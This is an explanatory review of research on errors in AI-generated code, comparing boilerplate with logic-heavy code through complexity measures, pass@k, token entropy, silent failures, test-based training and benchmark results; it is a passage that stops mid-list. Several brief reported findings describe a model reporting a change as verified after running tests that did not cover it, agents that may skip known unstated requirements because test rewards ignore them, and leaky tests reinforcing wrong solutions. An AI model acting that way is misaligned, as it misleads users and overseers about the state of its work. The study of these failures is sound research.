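# How reliably language models write code: errors in logic-heavy and template-like tasks

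## What logic-heavy and template-like code are, and how errors are counted

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is source code, so the models can also write software from a description in ordinary language, and they now produce a large share of all new code. Many programmers believe that models make few errors in routine code, because thousands of people have written nearly the same lines before, and more errors in code that has to follow rules particular to one task. If they are right, a team with little time for review can focus on the task-specific code. The belief is hard to test because neither kind of code has an agreed definition, and "error" means different things in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and in a product with paying customers.

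### From tokens to coding agents

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a whole number standing for a short piece of text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Software converts the request into tokens, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The result tends to be the most probable code, which is not necessarily correct. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) defines correct code as code that meets its specification, the statement of what the program must do.

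A coding agent runs a model in a loop with tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Without tools, the model can only return text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when Claude Code is asked to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error output, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes this as the agent stopping when it judges the task complete. Errors that produce no message, such as a wrong number, are therefore more likely to survive than crashes, whose error messages go back into the model's input and give the agent another try.

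### One billing service, two pieces of code

Template-like code, or boilerplate, follows a common pattern with little change. Logic-heavy code is code whose correctness depends on many linked decisions, conditions or calculations particular to the task. A company that sells monthly subscriptions needs both. It needs an endpoint, an address on its web server to which other programs send requests, that stores a new customer's record:

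```python
@app.post("/customers")
def create_customer(form):
    customer = Customer(name=form.name,
                        email=form.email,
                        country=form.country)
    db.add(customer)
    db.commit()
    return {"id": customer.id}
```

With different field names, this code would also work for a library or a dentist. The company also needs a function that calculates the refund when a customer changes plan mid-month. Suppose it has the following rules. A customer who moves to a cheaper plan gets back the price difference for the unused part of the month. A coupon lowers what the customer paid for the current month but does not carry over to the new plan. The company gives no refund for free trials or unpaid months, and it drops fractions of a cent.

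```python
def refund_cents(sub, new_plan, now):
    refund = 0
    if sub.is_paid and not sub.in_trial:
        price = sub.plan.price_cents
        if sub.coupon and sub.coupon.valid_at(sub.period_start):
            price = price * (100 - sub.coupon.percent) // 100
        if price > new_plan.price_cents:
            left = sub.period_end - now
            total = sub.period_end - sub.period_start
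            refund = (price - new_plan.price_cents) * left // total
    return refund
```

Suppose a customer moves from a $60 plan to a $30 plan with ten days left in a thirty-day month. Without a coupon, the refund is a third of the $30 price difference, or $10. If the customer paid $45 for the first plan because of a 25% coupon, the difference is $15 and the refund is $5.

A one-line change could make the function check whether the coupon is valid today (`now`) instead of at the start of the month. The altered line looks just as natural as the original, but if the coupon ran out on the fifteenth, the function omits the discount and pays $10 instead of $5.

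Companies choose their own billing rules for plan changes. Polar, a billing service, computes the unused credit as the old price times the seconds left, divided by the seconds in the period, and charges separately for the rest of the period on the new plan. Stripe, a larger payments company, also prorates (charges in proportion to time) to the second by default, but lets a business switch proration off, round to a larger unit of time, and set the direction of the rounding. A programmer or a model cannot derive the right refund from general knowledge of billing, so someone at the company has to specify the rules.

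### Counting decision points

The oldest common measure of the difference is cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe defined in *A Complexity Measure* (1976). McCabe represents a program as a graph, with blocks of straight-line code as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges. The complexity is *v* = *e* − *n* + 2*p*, for *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate routines. This is the number of independent paths from which one can build every route through the program. For an ordinary structured routine, it equals the number of decision points plus one, so one can calculate it without drawing the graph. A compound condition such as "paid and not in trial" counts as two decision points, since one could write it as two nested tests.

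The customer endpoint has no decision points, so its complexity is 1. The refund function has three `if` statements with five conditions in total, so its complexity is 6. Adding thirty more fields to the customer record would leave the endpoint's complexity at 1, because straight-line statements do not affect the count.

McCabe wanted a limit based on something other than length, because even a short program can have too many paths to test. A fifty-line program made of 25 consecutive `if` statements can have about 33.5 million distinct paths (2 to the power 25). He suggested a maximum cyclomatic complexity of 10 per routine, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", with an exception for routines that choose from a long list of independent cases. Such routines show that a high score doesn't reliably identify logic-heavy code. For example, a function that looks up the currency for each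 of forty countries can score about 40 and still be boilerplate.

### Where the boundary lies

No standard boundary separates template-like code from logic-heavy code. Nam, Horvath and colleagues (2019), in *MARBLE*, looked for a definition of boilerplate in the research literature, programmers' forums and a small survey, and found the idea to be mostly "I-know-it-when-I-see-it". They identified four properties: programmers find the code undesirable to write, it occurs often, its lines sit close together, and its structure varies little from one use to the next. All but the first, which is a matter of taste, can be measured. Their definition is narrower than everyday usage because they studied Java code that calls programming libraries and excluded the templates that web developers call boilerplate. *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI* (2024) drew a more practical distinction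 from interviews, describing boilerplate as code that gets a project running but adds nothing relevant to the business case.

The customer endpoint no longer fits that description once someone adds a rule, such as that two customers may not share an email address unless they belong to the same firm. Real code often mixes the two kinds in this way, so researchers who want to compare them sort tasks by a proxy they can measure or look up.

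One approach is to measure the code's complexity. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) computed cyclomatic complexity, length, nesting depth, function calls, data structures and recursion for the reference solutions to benchmark tasks. Such measures miss difficulty that does not show up in the code's structure. For example, swapping the numerator and denominator in the refund formula would leave every count the same. The measures also ignore the wording of the task, so a vague request with a short solution looks easy. Of the four benchmarks Sharifloo and colleagues examined, only the one made of contest problems showed a clear link between complexity and failure.

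Contest difficulty, the grade a programming competition gives its problems, is a better measure of how much thought a task takes. But the grade reflects how hard people find a problem, and contest problems state all their rules. A study that sorts tasks this way can therefore provide useful evidence about how well models write algorithms, but almost none about how well they implement a billing policy.

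Studies of real projects often rely on the label attached to a change, such as "docs" for documentation, "fix" for a repair or "feat" for a new feature. These labels are easy to collect and cover thousands of changes, but they are coarse, so the customer endpoint and the refund function would both be labelled "feat". *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset labelled by a language model, which adds some errors of its own.

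The remaining stand-in is a task's distance from known problems. A model may solve a hard task because the solution was in its training data. For this reason, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the test problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by hand. They noted that more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Distance is directly relevant to whether a task is template-like, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and a task with fresh wording may have a very familiar solution. A new task can also be easy, such as a form with an unusual set of fields.

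### Reasoning, specification and noticing

Much of the disagreement about which code is risky comes from confusing three properties of a task: how much reasoning it needs, how fully it is specified, and how easy a wrong answer is to notice. Logic-heavy code tends to need more reasoning, but it may be just as fully specified as other code, and its errors may be just as easy to notice.

A contest problem in graph theory may need a long chain of reasoning, but its statement is complete and a judge's program checks the answer in seconds. The customer endpoint needs hardly any reasoning, but its specification can omit rules, such as whether one email address may have two accounts or whether the company must record consent to marketing. If the model's code gets either rule wrong, the endpoint still stores records without an error, and the mistake surfaces months later, when someone sends a mailing.

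*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that made an error even though the reasoning was trivial and the rule was written down. The agent was working in business software under a policy of ordering only from American vendors, and it wrote code that judged each vendor by its name instead of its address. Neither a complexity count nor a contest grade would flag such a filter. Anyone who read the line with the policy in mind would probably catch the error, but it is hard to spot from the output alone, which is a list of plausible companies.

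A model can also read a specification correctly and still write code that doesn't follow it. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) gave models trading strategies in a trader's colloquial language and asked for code. In one version of the test, the models also received a menu of building blocks and had to name the ones the trader meant. Three of the four models got about 94% of this right. Among the 1,767 working programs written by a model that had read the instruction perfectly, 79% still traded differently from the intended strategy on more than a tenth of the relevant time steps. These were cheaper models, and no frontier model was tested with the menu, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for the best systems.

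### Tests, hidden tests and silent failure

A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For the refund function, a test might supply the $60 and $30 plans with ten days left and expect 1,000 cents. Chen and colleagues argued for judging generated code this way because the older method of comparing its text with a reference solution is unreliable when many different programs do the same job. They found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

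Benchmarks usually keep some or all of the tests hidden from the model, because a model that can see a test can write code that handles only that case. Hidden tests still cover only the cases their author thought of. For example, the faulty refund function, which checks the coupon on the wrong date, passes a test without a coupon and a test with a coupon valid all month. It fails only if a test includes a coupon that expires partway through the month.

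When no test catches such a fault, the code fails silently, meaning it runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark to expose these failures. They ran each generated trading program and a reference program on the same market data. They counted a silent failure if the generated program ran but matched the reference on fewer than 90% of the time steps at which either program held or sought a position. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tried, produced a running program for all 200 of its tasks. It reproduced 57.5% of the strategies exactly and failed silently on 27.5%. The 90% cut-off is a convention, and an ambiguous instruction may explain some of the mismatches. These caveats do less to explain why a language model acting as judge, which read the code but did not run it against the reference, approved all 55 silent failures.

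*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" more narrowly, to mean a repair that passes its tests but leaves the code insecure. It confirmed 170 of these among 1,030 agent runs. Many other failures are easier to notice. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) examined 446 generated projects and found that most failures came after the code could already run. It counted crashes and time-outs at that stage as failures, along with wrong answers.

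### pass@k

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can yield a right program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making *n* attempts at a task, counting the *c* that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct program. With 10 attempts and 3 correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@2 there are 45 possible pairs, of which 21 contain only failures, so the score is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51; Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, and recent work such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still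 uses the same formula with hidden tests.

Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who asks for code once and has no tests to identify a correct program. Using a higher *k* assumes a reliable way to recognise the right program among the wrong ones. Models with the same average can also behave very differently. A model that solves every task on three attempts out of ten has a pass@1 of 0.30, and so does a model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest. Allowing a second attempt raises the first model's score to 0.53 but leaves the other's at 0.30.

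Silent failures in agents look more like the second pattern. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared five wrong repairs that the same model had made to the same problem and found them nearly identical. The agent had misread the problem the same way each time. Agreement between two runs of an agent is thus weak evidence that either answer is right.

### From a failure rate to a defect rate

A benchmark failure rate is the share of test tasks on which a model's program failed. A defect rate in production is the number of faults per thousand lines or per release in software that people are using. No fixed formula converts one to the other.

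A model's failure rate can change greatly with the mix of tasks alone. In tests by Sharifloo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 of 164 HumanEval problems and 109 of 148 in a deliberately hard set built around software libraries. Some of those 109 failures occurred because the prompts left out details that the tests checked, such as the column names in an output file, so a program that used other sensible names failed.

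There are also several chances to catch a mistake between a model's first attempt and a running product. The agent may run the project's tests and try again. In most shared projects, the change then becomes a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, automated checks run on the change, other people discuss it line by line, and it is merged once the reviews and required checks are satisfied. The project's maintainers make the final decision, and the acceptance rate is the share of closed pull requests that they merged. This filtering should make defects in production rarer than failures in a benchmark. However, the errors that get through will disproportionately be silent ones, and Pinna and colleagues caution that merged changes may still contain bugs.

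Production error counts also depend on someone noticing the errors. The coupon fault in the refund function affects only customers whose discount expires partway through a month in which they also move to a cheaper plan. If a benchmark has a hidden test for this case, the code fails the whole task. The company records a defect only when a customer or an accountant reports it, and customers who receive five dollars too much seldom do.

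## Why logic-heavy code should be harder for a language model

Logic-heavy code should be harder for a language model because routine code is more familiar to it, and because a program full of task-specific rules works only if the model gets all of them right. Measurements of models' uncertainty while writing code fit these arguments fairly well. However, AI developers now also train models on programming problems with automatic tests, which should improve the logic that tests can check. The hardest remaining errors should then involve rules that nobody wrote down.

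### Training frequency

During training, a model adjusts its probabilities to match the text it processes. Thousands of programs copy form fields into a database record the way the customer endpoint does, so after `name=form.name,` a model will give nearly all its probability to something like `email=form.email`. The date in the refund function's coupon check is harder to predict, because the model can't learn it from other companies' code and has to infer it from the request.

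*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) measured how familiarity affects one narrow task, calling existing functions. It used 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project, half calling common outside libraries and half calling the project's own functions. Four small models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, invented an average of 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. The models saw only the snippets. A coding agent can open the file that defines a function, so the gap should be much smaller for agents.

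Calling an in-house function takes no more reasoning than calling a well-known library, so the models failed because the functions were unfamiliar. Logic-heavy code can also be familiar. Binary search, for example, depends on several exact conditions but appears in a great many textbooks and repositories. The frequency argument therefore predicts errors in unfamiliar code, whether or not that code is logic-heavy. It applies to logic-heavy code only to the extent that the logic is specific to one task.

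Familiar phrases can also lead a model to use a standard solution that doesn't fit the problem. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) gives examples of this. In one, the words "M is prime" led to a formula from modular arithmetic, when the problem needed dynamic programming, a method that builds an answer up from smaller cases. Experiments that alter familiar problems test for this kind of error directly.

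### How errors compound

To illustrate with assumed probabilities, suppose a logic-heavy program needs 20 decisions specific to the task, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.99. If the decisions are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the odds on the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If a routine program has 100 independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9999, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The routine program has five times as many steps but fails about one time in a hundred, while the logic-heavy one fails almost one time in five.

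Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, put both kinds of step into one formula:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *k* is the number of "key" tokens that depend on distant context or general knowledge, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. Treating the 20 decisions as key tokens and the 100 routine steps as the rest gives 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81, so nearly all the risk comes from the decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues proposed the formula in reply to an older argument that long outputs are bound to fail. If every token had a 1% error rate, a text of only 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, yet models regularly write much longer coherent texts. But their estimate that 5–10% of tokens are key comes mostly from ordinary prose, and they acknowledge that nobody had measured *k* and the two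 error rates together on one benchmark.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the assumptions behind such calculations. Each step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. On these assumptions, a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. It has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps at an accuracy of 0.99, and 693 steps at 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets a model handle ten times as much logic, so a disadvantage that looks large in one generation of models can nearly disappear in the next.

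Decisions in a real program are not independent, because a model that misreads the coupon rule will probably get every line that depends on it wrong. Errors therefore cluster in some programs and are absent from others. For the same error rate per decision, this clustering makes flawless programs more common. In the extreme case, where all 20 decisions are either all right or all wrong, the chance of a flawless program is 0.99 instead of 0.82.

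Early errors can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This effect begins only after a first error, so it does not change the chance of a flawless program, but it suggests that a faulty program will often have more than one fault.

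Reasoning before answering removed this effect in the models tested and let models complete longer chains. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of the running total in a single turn. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

The calculation also fails when an agent uses tests or self-correction to repair wrong decisions. If the agent finds and repairs nine out of ten, the error rate per decision falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 20 decisions are right rises from 0.82 to 0.98. But the agent needs a check that can detect the error. In the theoretical analysis of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a checker's value depends on whether it can check a constraint locally, using the earlier tokens that the constraint depends on. Such a checker can catch a misspelled field name in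 the refund function, but not a coupon check that uses the wrong date.

### Where models are uncertain

Researchers can look for the difference between routine steps and decisions in the probabilities a model assigns as it writes. The usual measure is token entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token *i* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model gives 99% to one token and 1% to another, the entropy is 0.06. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and four give 1.39.

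*AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the token at which a wrong program first departs from correct logic. The researchers had DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, attempt the HumanEval problems, always taking the most likely next token. They then compared the structure of each failed program with that of the reference solution, ignoring names and comments, to find mismatches such as an `if` in place of a `for`, or `>` in place of `>=`. A human annotator checked each mismatch and marked the earliest token where the logic diverged.

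This produced 46 "drift points" in 46 problems, and 40 of them (86.96%) were at the start of a line, where the model selects the kind of statement to write. For example, the model might write `return` and end the function when it should have written `for` to process the remaining items. The right token was often the model's second or third choice. Median entropy was 1.26 at the drift points and 0.03 at the other 2,889 steps in the same programs. Assuming natural logarithms, the uncertainty at a typical drift point was about the same as in a choice between three or four equally likely options, while at a typical other step one token had a probability of more than 99%.

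He and colleagues built a system that pauses at high-entropy steps and looks ahead from each candidate token before choosing one. It paused at 6.75% of steps on average and raised pass@1 by up to 20.9 percentage points in models of up to 8 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, since changing the choice at a few uncertain tokens changed whether the programs worked. The comparison behind the 86.96% figure ignored names, so it would miss a fault that only swaps one variable for another, such as `period_end` for `period_start`. These faults usually fall in the middle of a line, so the figure may overstate the share of errors that begin at line starts.

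The pattern also appears in hardware code. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model to write Verilog, a language that describes digital circuits, and computed the entropy of more than 210,000 tokens the model produced. Over 80% had entropy below 0.15. The lowest values were almost all in fixed syntax, such as module headers and port lists. The highest were in the conditions and triggers that determine when a circuit acts, and in operations on its data. The entropy of a word could also vary by position, as with `begin`, which was predictable where the grammar required it and uncertain where the structure was still open. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar split in code generation more broadly, with higher entropy at meaningful variables and control-flow operators.

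These results support the idea that fixed syntax is easier to predict than decisions. But predictable and uncertain tokens appear side by side in the same program, so the results do not show that whole logic-heavy tasks fail more often than whole template-like ones.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, instead used human judgement to study code completion, where a model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. They marked the spots where users had corrected a model's suggestions, and professional annotators kept only those where the model should have left a placeholder for the user to fill in. This gave 523 samples, and the annotators agreed well with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had substantially higher entropy at these spots than in the rest of the code.

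Zhu and colleagues distinguish two causes of such uncertainty. The model may lack knowledge, such as how to call a particular library, in which case a stronger model would do better. Or the context may not contain the answer, and a stronger model would not help, as when a programmer has decided how many times a loop should repeat but has not typed the number yet.

Entropy can also be used to test the frequency argument. In *Prior Knowledge or Search*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had two models write the same seven numerical routines in several languages for graphics chips. CUDA, Nvidia's language, is common in public code, while TVM IR, an internal format of the TVM compiler, is rare. Mean entropy was 0.058 in CUDA and 0.099 in TVM IR for gpt-oss-120b, and 0.101 and 0.160 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Because the routines were the same, the gap must come from the language, although a rare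 language may also be harder for other reasons.

Redko and colleagues also gave models five rounds of feedback on their programs. On one set of tasks, the share of correct programs from gpt-oss-120b rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. The TVM IR share may have started higher because the model received a correct but unoptimised program to work from. Because the tasks differed in more than the language, Redko and colleagues do not attribute the result to familiarity alone. If familiarity is the cause, self-correction works worst on unfamiliar code, where models need it most.

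None of these studies shows that an uncertain token is a wrong one. In the AdaDec data, a quarter of the ordinary steps (more than 700 tokens) had entropy above 0.34, compared with 46 drift points. Many uncertain choices are harmless, such as whether to call a variable `refund` or `amount`. Models can also be confidently wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that inserting a placeholder wherever entropy passed a fixed threshold saved users no editing overall. Some researchers use entropy to predict which whole programs are wrong. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) does this using only the most uncertain tokens, because averaging over the whole program dilutes them. All the models in these entropy studies are well behind the current frontier, and most are small.

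### Training on problems with tests

The frequency argument depends on the model mostly imitating its training text. Reinforcement learning makes this less true. The model makes several attempts at a programming problem, software runs each attempt against unit tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A piece of logic can be rare in human code and still become easy for the model, as long as some attempts are correct and pass the tests.

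In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an open Nvidia model on requests for changes to real software projects, rewarding an attempt only if it passed every hidden test. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of coding tasks graded by hidden tests, the share of tasks solved rose from 86.9% to 92.1%, which cut failures by two-fifths. But on the older SWE-bench Verified, the score went from 73.3% to 72.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

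Much of the improvement seems to come from better checking. The trained model created its own test or scratch file in 32.6% of attempts on SWE-bench Pro V2, up from 14.3%. In one task, a chat application had to read login settings under their official name, but both versions of the model first wrote a lookup that used a provisional name. The original model ran the existing tests, which did not cover the new settings, and reported the change as verified. The trained model wrote a temporary test, which failed, then traced the cause and fixed the lookup.

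Mehta and Chen also had AI agents compare the two models' attempts on 30 tasks that only the trained model had solved. In 13 of them, the original model had dropped or misread a requirement that the task stated or clearly implied. In 8, it had checked its work but missed the error. In 5, it had broken something that already worked. All 30 are tasks where training helped, so the sample shows which errors this training can fix, not which remain.

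Shi and Gao used the same approach for Verilog, with rewards for code that compiles, has the right interface and behaves correctly. They trained only on the high-entropy tokens because they expected the model to handle fixed syntax well already. Given five attempts per task, their model produced a working design for 68.9% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier system. The earlier systems started from different models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

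This kind of training can only reward what the tests check, so the model can learn errors that the tests miss. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) also points out this limit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public training sets in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors do not average out, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time and training keeps reinforcing it.

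A more basic limit is that tests may not capture what people want. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team writes that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". The team's training tasks came from real pull requests, where the full intent may depend on offline discussions, the project's past conventions or what the maintainers expect. Some task descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private chat messages. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to have an unclear description or tests that didn't match it. Some benchmark tasks that seem to involve hard logic therefore depend on a rule that the model had no way to know.

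### Rules nobody wrote down

Suppose training raises a model's chance of getting each of 19 decisions in a program right to 0.999, but a 20th depends on a rule missing from the request, which the model guesses correctly half the time. The chance that the whole program is right is then 0.49, and nearly all the risk comes from that one rule. Boilerplate has the same problem when the request omits a rule, such as the one about shared email addresses in the customer endpoint.

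*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which is undocumented and often not yet put into words. A more careful agent could find implicit rules by itself, but somebody has to supply the tacit ones.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case study in which an agent migrated an old business system. The agent carried over explicit rules, such as validations, but missed implicit ones in optional parameters, configuration values and conditions on forms. In a feature that managed consumption types, it lost an option to leave out the energy type and a rule against deleting certain codes. In two other features, it dropped a filter that required an identifier greater than zero. All of this is close to boilerplate and needs little reasoning.

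*PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that missed an unwritten agreement between components. The agreement appeared nowhere in the request, the function's signature or the source code the function depended on. Nothing the agent could see suggested that anything was missing, so it confidently submitted a well-formed program that failed every test. Training might make such omissions more common. *TestJack* (2026) suggests that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour that the tests do not cover.

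When a request is incomplete, a model often makes the same mistake on every attempt, so a majority vote over several attempts cannot catch it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. One task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. The models repeated the same wrong behaviour in over 10% of cases on the original tasks of MBPP, a set of beginner Python problems, and in over 50% when the researchers added gaps, ambiguities or contradictions to the tasks.

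*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports an experiment in which writing the rules down helped. The 72 participants each used ChatGPT-4o, already an old model by then, to write one of two short Python programs. One program suggested meeting times, and the other checked whether a set of resources could satisfy a list of requests. A third of the participants prompted the model however they liked. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest used a longer template that also covered what must always hold, what must never happen, how to treat edge cases and how to break ties.

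Participants without a template failed 21.5 of 33 hidden tests on average, compared with 19.7 for those with the short template and 11.4 for those with the longer one. The biggest drop was in violations of conditions that must always hold, from 93% of the relevant tests to 31%. Even with the longer template, only one of 24 programs passed every test. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an adjusted model that corrected for multiple comparisons. Onagh and Nayebi also based some of the hidden tests on rules they considered plausible for each task, and a reasonable participant could have chosen others.

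## Benchmark scores by type of task

In 2025, models did worse on some kinds of benchmark task than on others, as expected if unfamiliar code, linked decisions and unstated rules all cause errors. They solved nearly all beginner exercises and failed many contest problems. They failed most often on tasks that mainly involved calling existing libraries, even though these tasks involve fewer decisions than contest problems. Since then, the strongest systems have overtaken the best human contestants, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to how current models handle well-specified logic.

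### Four kinds of task

The problems in HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) can be solved with small functions that need only simple algorithms and core Python features. The reference solutions in both benchmarks average between six and seven lines.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model receives a problem statement with example inputs and outputs, and its program must pass hidden tests. The benchmark's maintainers have added new problems over time so that researchers can test a model on ones published after it was trained.

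BigCodeBench requires models to combine outside libraries. One task is to generate sales figures starting on a given date and forecast future sales by regression. Another is to convert the files in one folder to CSV, a plain table format, and save them in a second folder. BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of the most difficult tasks.

Of the four benchmarks, LiveCodeBench is the closest to pure logic-heavy code with a complete specification. BigCodeBench-Hard is closer to everyday programming. The individual steps in its tasks are often template-like, since reading a file or fitting a regression takes a few standard calls, but each task combines them differently.

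### Scores in 2025

Sharifloo and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks from these benchmarks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, and all six are now well behind the best models. The LiveCodeBench problems dated from January to April 2025.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Failed by all six models | Average cyclomatic complexity | Average length (lines) | Average function calls |
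|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2 (1%) | 1 | 3.34 | 6.30 | 3.10 |
| MBPP | 378 | 11 (3%) | 2 | 2.58 | 6.68 | 2.07 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 54 (31%) | 35 | 9.00 | 29.54 | 12.97 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 109 (74%) | 76 | 4.66 | 15.91 | 11.89 |

The last three columns describe the reference solutions. The failure rate does not rise with cyclomatic complexity between benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard has about half the complexity of LiveCodeBench but more than twice the failure rate. If decisions were the main source of errors, the failure rate should rise with complexity both between benchmarks and within each one.

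Sharifloo and colleagues used linear regression to test how well each measure of complexity predicted the failure rate within benchmarks. They reported R², the share of the variation in failures that a straight-line relationship accounts for. On LiveCodeBench, cyclomatic complexity, length and the number of function calls all predicted failure, with R² values of up to 0.32, so none of them alone accounted for as much as a third of the variation.

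On HumanEval and MBPP, complexity explained almost none of the variation in results, partly because the results varied little. All six models solved 69% of the HumanEval tasks and 84% of the MBPP tasks, and most solutions in both sets are short and simple.

On BigCodeBench-Hard, Sharifloo and colleagues report R² values of about 0.14 to 0.15 for length and nesting depth, which they describe as not statistically significant (p-values of about 0.07 to 0.09). These figures are hard to reconcile, because an R² of 0.14 across 148 separate tasks would normally be highly significant. The link may therefore be stronger than they concluded, though it would still be much weaker than on LiveCodeBench.

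### Why models failed more library tasks

Part of the gap between the two harder benchmarks comes from how the tasks were chosen. BigCodeBench-Hard contains only difficult tasks, while LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard ones. A random sample of library tasks should give a lower failure rate than 74%.

Library code can also be difficult in ways that do not add decision points to the solution. Dividing the averages in the table gives about 0.75 function calls per line in BigCodeBench-Hard, compared with 0.44 in LiveCodeBench. To use a library function correctly, a model has to know which inputs the function accepts, what it returns and how it treats missing or unusual data.

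Sharifloo and colleagues attribute many of the failures to prompts that left out details the tests checked, such as the column names mentioned earlier. A model could also fail by following convention instead of the prompt. In one task, the program had to go through the IP addresses in a network. Claude Sonnet 4's program skipped two addresses reserved for special purposes, as is usual in Python. Llama 3.3 70B's program followed the prompt's literal wording by including every address, and it passed.

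The overall scores fit this explanation. Llama had the most failures of the six models on both HumanEval and MBPP, but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard. Failure rates also varied much less on BigCodeBench-Hard (68% to 77%) than on LiveCodeBench (31% to 63%). If BigCodeBench-Hard had mainly measured programming ability, the stronger models should have failed less often than the others.

Some of these failures would also matter outside a benchmark. If accounting software requires particular column names in a file that a model's program produces, the software will break when the program uses other sensible names. But a coding agent could look up the names in the accounting software's code or ask someone, while the models in this experiment had one attempt and nothing to consult. The 74% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often models get library code wrong in practice. It does show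 that code requiring few decisions can still often be wrong when the request leaves out details.

### Which contest problems were hard

Even among contest problems, models did not always make more errors on those that required more logic. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 problems from leading contests, which medallists from international programming olympiads sorted by the kind of thinking each requires.

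- Knowledge-heavy problems are straightforward for someone who knows the right technique or has a template ready. One example is to find the fewest changes that make one string of zeros and ones appear inside another, which is a direct application of a standard method, the fast Fourier transform.
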